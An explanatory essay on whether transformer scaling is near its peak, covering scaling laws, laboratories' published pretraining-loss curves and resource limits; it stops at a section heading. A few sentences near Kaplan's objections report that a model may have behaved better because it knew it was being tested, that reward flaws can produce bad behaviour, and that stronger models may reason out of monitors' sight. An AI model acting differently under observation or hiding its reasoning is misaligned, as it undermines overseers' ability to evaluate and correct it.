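# How far AI may improve in the next five to ten years, and whether transformer scaling is near its peak

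## What does it mean to say that transformer scaling is near its peak?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and, increasingly, sequences of actions on a computer. Nearly all the leading ones use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Since about 2018, developers have improved these models mainly by scaling, which means training larger transformers on more data with more computing power. Scaling took the models from barely being able to write a coherent paragraph to writing working software.

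Since late 2024, several well-known researchers have argued that scaling is near its peak and that further progress will have to come from elsewhere. Others, including scientists who lead the largest laboratories, expect scaling to keep producing improvements. The two groups often mean different things by "near its peak", and readers need to know something about what scaling increases and what it improves to tell those meanings apart.

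### How a transformer learns, and what scaling enlarges

A transformer works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, often dozens of them. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text draw directly on other positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. For example, the position holding the word "she" can take in information from a name two hundred words back in a single step, while older designs had to carry the name forward word by word. Training can also process all the positions in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips because they do many multiplications in parallel. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

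Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The training program feeds the network a passage, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that training can change) to make the right token slightly more probable. It does this for trillions of tokens. Developers measure success by the pretraining loss, which is the average error of these predictions on text kept out of training, so a lower loss is better. The error for a single token is the natural logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave to the right token, so a probability of one in four gives an error of about 1.39. An average loss of 2.0 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

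Pretraining produces a model that continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training covers everything that developers do to the model afterwards. They usually train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The scores can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Training with automatic checks has produced models that write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning as text, before they answer. These models use more computing power on each question, which is called answer-time computation. Post-training and answer-time computation can both improve a model's performance without changing its pretraining loss, so a peak in pretraining would not by itself mean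 that AI had peaked.

Scaling, in the narrow sense that most of this debate concerns, enlarges three quantities. They are the number of parameters, N; the number of training tokens, D; and the training compute, C, which counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual approximation that ties them together:

C ≈ 6ND

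The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 operations.

The three quantities don't have to grow together. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while training compute has kept rising. The plateau in reported model size therefore doesn't mean that scaling has ended.

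### The scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that the loss of transformers falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Each tenfold increase in compute, for example, therefore cuts the loss by the same fraction, but the fifth such increase takes 10,000 times as much additional compute as the first.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their ways of summarising the results was a formula:

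L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because language is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^b is the penalty for having finite data. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate by fitting the curve to their training runs, and a and b determine how fast each penalty shrinks as N and D grow. Scaling can reduce only the difference between L and E, which is called the reducible loss.

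*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that if a model is too small for its data, more text mostly repeats patterns the model cannot represent, and if it has too little data for its size, the extra parameters stay undertrained. Each compute budget has a best split between model size and data. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at equal rates, so doubling the model calls for doubling the data. By that standard, the largest models of the day had far too little data. The team tested the finding by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

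The 2020 work by Kaplan's team favoured much larger models with comparatively little data. A developer who kept following that advice would have seen disappointing returns and might have concluded that the transformer was near its peak. Researchers still differ on why the advice was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolating from the early stages of training runs that had not converged, whereas *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes it to leaving the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of the count. On either account, the limit came from one way of dividing compute between model size and data, not from the transformer itself.

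Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data and refitted the formula. They found that the published constants matched the data poorly and that the published margins of error were implausibly narrow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the practical advice depended on such details and found it robust. However, the two sets of constants still give somewhat different estimates of how much models improve with more compute.

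If N and D are chosen to minimize the sum of the two penalties for a given C, then N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)), D grows in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)), and both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). The exponent ab/(a+b), which sets how fast the penalties shrink as C grows, is 0.154 with the original constants and 0.178 with the re-fitted ones.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
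|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Share of reducible loss that ten times the compute removes | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss that can be removed, and halving that loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute. The changes look small in absolute terms. With the original constants, the predicted loss for a model of Chinchilla's size and data is 1.94, and ten times the compute would reduce it to 1.86. With the re-fitted constants, it would fall from 1.97 to 1.92.

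These figures deserve some caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls such a law a local empirical model, since different experiments give different slopes. Today's largest models are also far bigger than anything in the 2022 experiments and are trained on different mixtures of data. The floor, E, is especially uncertain. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above E with the original constants and 0.16 above it with the re-fitted ones, so two estimates of the remaining reducible loss, based on largely the same runs, differ by more than a third. Nobody can tell from such a fit how close current models are to the floor.

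Developers also do not always aim for the lowest possible loss. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects to answer billions of questions may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer, because each answer then costs less. That model's loss will be higher than the lowest achievable with the same training compute, and anyone who ignored this choice when comparing models would mistake the higher loss for a failure of the scaling law.

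### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Even a drop as small as that from 1.94 to 1.86 can make a noticeable difference on long tasks, because errors compound. If a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the chance of finishing is p^n. A model that is right on 99 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row, while one that is right on 99.9 per cent has an even chance of completing about 693. On a task of 100 steps, the first model succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent.

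A model that is 99 per cent accurate and one that is 99.9 per cent accurate would score almost the same on a short quiz. But an employer who wanted a day's work done without supervision would find the first close to useless and the second fairly dependable. When errors are rare, the length of task a model can finish is inversely proportional to its error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Further gains in accuracy therefore matter more as a model approaches perfection.

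The example leaves out the fact that real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, which lets them finish longer tasks. It also leaves out differences in difficulty between steps. One hard step may cause a task to fail, whatever the average difficulty.

It also doesn't show how loss translates into accuracy per step. Suppose, for illustration, that the error per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss. Ten times the compute would then lengthen the tasks a model can finish by only 40 to 50 per cent. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would take some 400,000 times the compute on the re-fitted constants and about 3 million times on the original ones, which is more than any developer has. The assumption of proportionality may well be too pessimistic, since loss averages over every token, including many that hardly matter, and accuracy on the few decisive ones can improve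 much faster. But if the true relation is close to proportional, models have become able to do long tasks largely through post-training, better methods and answer-time computation, all of which build on pretraining.

### Four claims in one phrase

Saying that transformer scaling is near its peak may mean that **pretraining loss has stopped falling**. A larger training run would refute this claim if its loss on held-out text were lower than its predecessor's by about as much as the fitted law implies. Both models would have to be tested on the same text, because some kinds of text are easier to predict. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison, since laboratories rarely publish the loss of their largest models. A curve that flattens on an ordinary chart is not evidence either way, because every power law flattens there. Evidence for the claim would be excess loss (the loss above the irreducible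 term E) bending away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, but uncertainty about E makes even that hard to judge.

The person may instead mean that **each gain now costs too much**, even though loss still falls. Under the scaling law, a constant proportional gain has always needed a tenfold increase in compute, so the question is whether the gain is worth the money. If a model that cost ten times as much as the last one earned back the difference, the claim would be false for that generation at least. It would also be false if better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance so quickly that developers got the effect of a tenfold increase without paying ten times as much. People who make this claim should say what price is too high, because otherwise it is compatible with almost any outcome.

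A third meaning is that **data, power or money will run out**. This is a forecast and needs a date. It would be refuted if the inputs were still growing at their past rate on that date, or if developers found an equally good substitute for the scarce one. The formula gives some idea of how a data shortage would affect progress. If D stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the penalty for finite size disappears but the penalty for finite data remains. That would remove about a third of Chinchilla's reducible loss on the original constants, and about half on the re-fit. More compute could not reduce the loss further with the same text.

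Developers can train on the same text more than once, but *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* describes an extension of the scaling law in which repeated data counts for less than fresh data. In this extension, parameters beyond what the data can support also add little, because they learn the same features again. Developers could also train on text written by other models. Stanford HAI reports that such synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining, though it sees promise in better data selection and in post-training. Estimates of how much usable data remains change considerably when they include images and video.

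The strongest version of the claim is that **the design cannot reach some abilities at any size**. No loss curve can settle this, because the floor E applies only to predicting the next token in a certain body of data. A model might come very close to that floor and still lack an ability that predicting the data rarely requires. A transformer that showed the ability would refute the claim, provided that the test ruled out memorised answers and the critic had named the ability in advance. Disputes tend to be about whether the critic did so, and about what counts as a transformer. Current systems combine the network with tools, search and repeated attempts, so a critic can fairly ask which part produced the result.

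None of the four versions implies another. Loss could keep falling as predicted while training became unaffordable. Training text could run out even though more of it would still have improved the models. Transformers could be incapable of some kinds of learning and still do most office work. Evidence against one version is therefore often not evidence against the others, and in much of the public argument one side refutes a claim that the other did not make.

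### Who holds which view

Ilya Sutskever's remarks did the most to set off the present debate. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and now leads a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. Edwards reports in *A Bitter Lesson* that at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the field had reached "peak data". That claim by itself is only about the supply of data. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an "age of research", now with very large computers. This is closer to saying that applying more compute to the existing recipe will bring too little improvement. He still expects progress to continue, and founded his company on that expectation.

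Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, however large they become. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that such networks remain unreliable without explicit symbolic reasoning, and published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Models have improved enormously since then, which counts against the title more than against his complaint about reliability. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, distinguishes between skill acquired from large amounts of training data and the ability to adapt to something new, and doubts that more pretraining produces the second. All three are mainly making the claim about design, so they would not change their minds just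 because loss kept falling as models grew.

On the other side, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that deep-learning systems might be less than a decade from superintelligence. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws and then co-founded Anthropic, has said that when scaling appears to fail, he first suspects a mistake in the training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote that paper and has long argued that capability keeps rising as developers add compute. Their inside knowledge of the largest training runs gives their views some weight, but they also lead companies that need investors to believe in the next run. The critics aren't disinterested either, since Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet have each founded companies looking for a different route.

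A more detached assessment came in November 2026 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes an expert panel every five years to review the field. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel, whose report is titled *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions. The first is that scaling drove the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years but is running into constraints of data and compute, which are moving the frontier towards reasoning and computation at answer time. The last is that few people foresaw where AI would be today and that, if the pace holds, the next five years should be just as surprising.

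In *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) describes the constraints as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. She adds that the panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The panel's claims are therefore about inputs and cost. Neither account has the panel saying that loss has stopped falling or that transformers have a fixed limit, and the headline is stronger than the conclusion it reports. The panel also says that "AI is not yet paying its way", but this concerns the returns on AI investment as a whole and doesn't show that the next training run would lose money.

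The panel's first and last conclusions are compatible, because the pace of progress can hold if answer-time computation and better methods take over as pretraining slows. But the panel commits itself to very little in the last conclusion, which applies only "if the current pace is sustained", and whether it will be is the point in dispute. The panel has reason to be careful. In its notice of Wooldridge's talk on the report, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) says that he would review the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

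The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey from the same institute, Stanford HAI, says by contrast that AI capability "is not plateauing". One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, on which scores rose from 60 per cent to near 100 per cent in a single year. The example is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI audited the test in February 2026 and found that many of the problems it checked rejected correct solutions and that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data. Even a sound benchmark would not refute the AI100 panel's point, because scores reflect the combined effect of pretraining, post-training and answer-time computation, so gains in the last two could mask a slowdown in pretraining.

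## Has pretraining stopped improving?

The belief that pretraining had stopped improving took hold in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of one another that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their next large models. The newsletter Understanding AI gathered the reports that week in *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* OpenAI had trained a successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, but it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A forthcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations, and Anthropic kept postponing Claude 3.5 Opus. GPT-4 was by then twenty months old and OpenAI had released no larger successor, so the reports seemed to explain a delay that outsiders had already noticed.

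The reports described Orion's quality and performance but didn't establish what had gone wrong. Its loss may have been higher than the scaling law predicted, or the loss may have fallen as predicted while the model was less useful than people had hoped. Only the first would mean that pretraining was failing to improve text prediction as expected.

A third possibility was that the large models worked but the companies preferred not to sell them. A month later, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected. On this account, Anthropic withheld the model and used it to produce training data and reward signals for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is plausible because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. But the idea of a wall had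 already spread beyond the industry. In January, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that pretraining would keep improving models, just as evidence was growing that it "may be hitting a wall".

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost far more to use than GPT-4o, and many users found it only modestly better. GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI called it "a significant leap in intelligence" in its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), but many people had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and didn't see it. The research group Epoch AI then estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 didn't test whether scaling up training compute still works, though its release suggests that OpenAI saw better returns at the time from other methods,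 mainly training models to reason.

### What OpenAI disclosed

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained) in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Until then, outsiders had to argue about whether pretraining was still improving without the one series of numbers that could settle the question. The test set is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, as the Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

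Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, then nearly levelled off. GPT-4o, in 2024, had a loss of 0.904. GPT-4.5 was an exception at 0.876, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased internal model 0.732. These losses correspond to an average probability (geometric mean) for the correct next token of about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5, 40 per cent for GPT-4, and 48 per cent for the internal model.

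METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the series two days later and fitted two straight lines to it. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the newer rate lower the loss by as much as five years at the older one. The factor is uncertain because two slopes and the date of a break were estimated from only thirteen models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that METR put the speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times. METR also cautioned that progress in general ability had not sped up to match.

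Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation that there was never a plateau. That is right about 2026 but harder to reconcile with 2023 to 2025, when nearly all of OpenAI's new models had base models about as good as GPT-4's. People who inferred from OpenAI's products in that period that its pretraining had stalled were right, whatever the cause.

Pachocki argues that the loss matters because new abilities have appeared as it fell. At a loss of 0.99, a model could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91, it could use a chain of thought productively, which led OpenAI to train models specifically for reasoning. Below 0.8, models gained what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems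 for over a year, and that important results began to arrive one after another once it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 and says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after the fact, and he stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Post-training also changed greatly over the same years, so the mathematical results may be due as much to it as to the better base model. The pairings make it reasonable to expect new abilities from a lower loss, but they give little idea of what those abilities will be.

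### Is the fall real?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written about the economics of AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. A small test set makes each measurement noisier, but it would not by itself make every model since early 2026 look better than the last, since they are all tested on the same data.

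A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could distort the comparison more systematically. OpenAI adopted a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. With a larger vocabulary, the average token holds more characters, so it is harder to predict. If tokens grew by 3 per cent, the loss of an equally skilled model would be about 0.027 higher, which is more than a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate. The change could therefore have hidden real improvement during the flat stretch around 2024. It could not have caused the steep fall two years later unless OpenAI had gone back to shorter tokens.

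A more serious problem is that the test covers only company code. If OpenAI put more code into its training mixture in 2026, or more recent code that used the same libraries as the test set, the loss on company code would fall, but the models might predict text about history or medicine no better than before. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the snapshot, later ones may also predict it unusually well. One series from one domain can't rule out these explanations.

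In one outside check, Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, as HeadTopics reports in *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. The test set therefore doesn't favor only OpenAI's models, although Microsoft may also have trained on a lot of code.

Anthropic's own loss curve is the better check. Kaplan (2026) published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to Pachocki. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295 a year later. Three successive Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and the best internal model had a loss of 0.225 in November. The two laboratories' loss values can't be compared directly because each uses its own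 data and units, but Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the shapes of their curves can be.

Anthropic's curve also has a flat stretch and steepens in 2026. The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the November model. This crude comparison of end points gives a speed-up of about two, whereas METR found about seven at OpenAI. A quirk of OpenAI's codebase couldn't have affected Anthropic's curve, so at least part of the acceleration is very probably real. It is still unclear how much of the sevenfold figure is due to OpenAI's particular test or history.

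### Why 2026?

According to Raschka's caption, OpenAI's chart places each model at its date of release or evaluation, but a product's base model can be much older. If OpenAI kept improving its methods through 2024 and 2025 while releasing new products on old base models, the chart would show no progress for two years and then a sudden jump. The pseudonymous writer gw has proposed a similar explanation on the forum LessWrong, in which delayed research and unused compute reached OpenAI's models together. This is compatible with a footnote, described by the Free Press Journal, in which OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

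Automation is the other candidate. OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and Pachocki thinks that AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He reasons that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so an AI that searches tirelessly might find many of them quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some outside evidence that AI is speeding up research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

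If the recent speed-up came from a backlog, progress should slow towards its long-run average once the backlog runs out, whereas help from AI should persist and may grow. The average from GPT-4 to the internal model of November 2026 is about 0.05 a year, more than twice the rate before the break and a third of the rate after it. OpenAI's internal model needs to improve by another 0.032 to reach 0.70, the upper edge of the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. That would take two and a half months at the recent rate and eight months at the average rate.

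Slow progress in 2027 would not prove the backlog theory, however, because the laboratories may slow down on purpose. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making models do what their developers intend). Pachocki published his figures to propose that laboratories agree on levels of loss that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

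### Lower loss and greater ability

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for such a limit, mainly because it does not measure whatever reinforcement learning adds. To show this, he compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's method of combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 took from his charts.

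| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Loss on Anthropic's test | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | | 0.238 | 175.8 |
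| Internal model, November 2026 | | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The scores are not fully comparable across companies, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, but this doesn't affect comparisons between models from the same company.

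The table also shows why the plateau in pretraining was hard to see from outside, or easy to deny. The ability of OpenAI's models grew faster during the plateau than after it. In the eleven months between the releases of GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's loss changed by 0.002 and its score rose by 24 points a year. Over the next nineteen months, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by about 17 points a year.

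Epoch AI's wider data show similar timing. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public ECI began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, in the middle of the period when loss was flat. A later Epoch AI study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The best description overall was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

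Epoch cautions that the three measures that sped up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, didn't speed up. That test allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a change. Still, the WeirdML result fits the view that the acceleration of 2024 came from new kinds of training and longer answers, and was strongest in the areas developers targeted with them.

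The blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once on the ECI, OpenAI with its first reasoning models and Anthropic later. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled since October 2025, and that the scores of its public models alone could be read as a steady trend with a single step up at Mythos Preview. Tracking only the best model from any company can make two separate steps look like continuous acceleration. Extending such a curve to 2031 assumes that more steps will follow.

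OpenAI's sevenfold speed-up in pretraining had surprisingly little visible effect on ECI. The scale may be part of the reason. The size of an ECI point depends on how Epoch's statistical model spaces out the benchmarks, and a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in usefulness. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning delivered its largest gains in 2024 and 2025, when it was new, and better base models have since made up for its smaller gains. In that case, the steady trend in ability would have slowed in 2026 if pretraining had stayed flat. METR's finding that the relation between loss and ECI is unstable is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

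Kaplan's remaining objections are to using loss to limit development. A measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law), and loss is especially easy to manipulate. A developer could worsen the loss without weakening the finished product by altering the end of the training schedule or adding a second training objective, and customers do not pay for low loss. He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and intense training can turn a scoring flaw in any one of them into bad behaviour.

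Kaplan cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together as evidence that stronger base models are safer. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger base models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

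The point about Goodhart's law matters most for judging whether pretraining has plateaued. So far neither company has had much reason to make its loss look worse than it is. An agreed cap would give both a reason, so a flat stretch in the figures for 2027 or 2028 would be weaker evidence that pretraining had stalled than the flat stretch of 2024 was.

### Which claims the curves touch

The two series show that pretraining loss has kept falling, which refutes the plainest version of the claim. Both companies' best models now have a much lower loss than their best models of a year ago. The claim was close to true of the models that OpenAI released between 2023 and 2025, which is probably why so many informed people believed it, and it could become true again.

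The disclosures help much less in judging whether loss is falling as the scaling law predicts. Raschka wishes that OpenAI had plotted loss against training compute instead of the calendar. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. The uncertain floor, E, also makes the scaling law harder to check. Mint reports in *What is perplexity metric* that Pachocki lists this uncertainty among the weaknesses of his measure, because nobody knows how predictable the test code is even in principle.

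Depending on the floor, the same published numbers are consistent with a modest advance or an enormous one. The exponents of the two Chinchilla fits can illustrate this, although they came from ordinary text. With those exponents and a floor of zero, the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to the internal model's 0.732 would be equivalent to only three to four times as much compute. With a floor of 0.5 it would be equivalent to 23 to 37 times as much, and with a floor of 0.6, between 110 and 225 times.

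GPT-4.5 is a partial exception, because its loss is some evidence of how much compute an improvement takes, whatever the floor is. If it took ten times GPT-4's compute, the fitted laws predict that it would remove about a third of the reducible loss. Its loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.876, which would be a third only if the floor were near 0.8, and OpenAI's later models have gone far below 0.8. So if the compute estimate is right, GPT-4.5 did fall short of the laws, and the reporters of November 2024 were right about it. The change of tokenizer may account for some of the shortfall. But a mistake in training could also have caused a single disappointing run, and judging by its later models, OpenAI seems to have found a way around whatever held GPT-4.5 back.

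The version of the claim about cost has therefore not been refuted, but it has become harder to defend. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them much less. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, but outsiders had commonly assumed that Anthropic was using more. Kaplan says that better algorithms have dominated recent progress, and that a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A model can therefore be very expensive to develop even if its final training run is cheap.

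If Kaplan is right, the fall in loss owes more to research than to applying more compute to a fixed recipe. That supports Sutskever, who said roughly that the field would need such research. But the research improved the pretraining of large language models, a stage many had written off, and in that respect the curves contradict him. They give no sign that pretraining is exhausted, though they can't show how long the supply of text, chips and electricity will last, or whether a transformer with a still lower loss would learn the things LeCun and Chollet say it can't.

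## Will data, power, chips or money run out by 2036?

The laboratories' loss curves show that pretraining still improves models, but larger runs need more text, electricity, chips and money, and developers can't keep multiplying all of these indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024, estimated how much of each input a single developer could obtain by 2030, then compared the limits by converting each into the largest training run it would support. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, about as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

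How soon a developer could reach the feasible run depends on how fast training compute grows. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval 4 to 6), and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The feasible run is 400 times larger. At fivefold growth a year, a 400-fold increase takes ln 400 / ln 5, or about 3.7 years, so a developer at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2025 would get there around the middle of 2029. At fourfold growth it would get there in early 2030, and at 2.5-fold growth in 2032.

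The table applies the same arithmetic to each limit in the 2024 study. The ceilings are estimates for 2030, so they would be lower before then and probably higher afterwards.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) | When growth of five times a year would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 2027 to 2029 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2028 to 2030 |
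| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2029 to 2031 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2028 to 2033 |
| Delay inside the run | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 2031 to 2033 |

The fivefold trend may already have broken, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of what Grok 4 used. If leading developers can stay at that level, the limits on a single training run matter less than the limits on a company's total computing power.

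### Text

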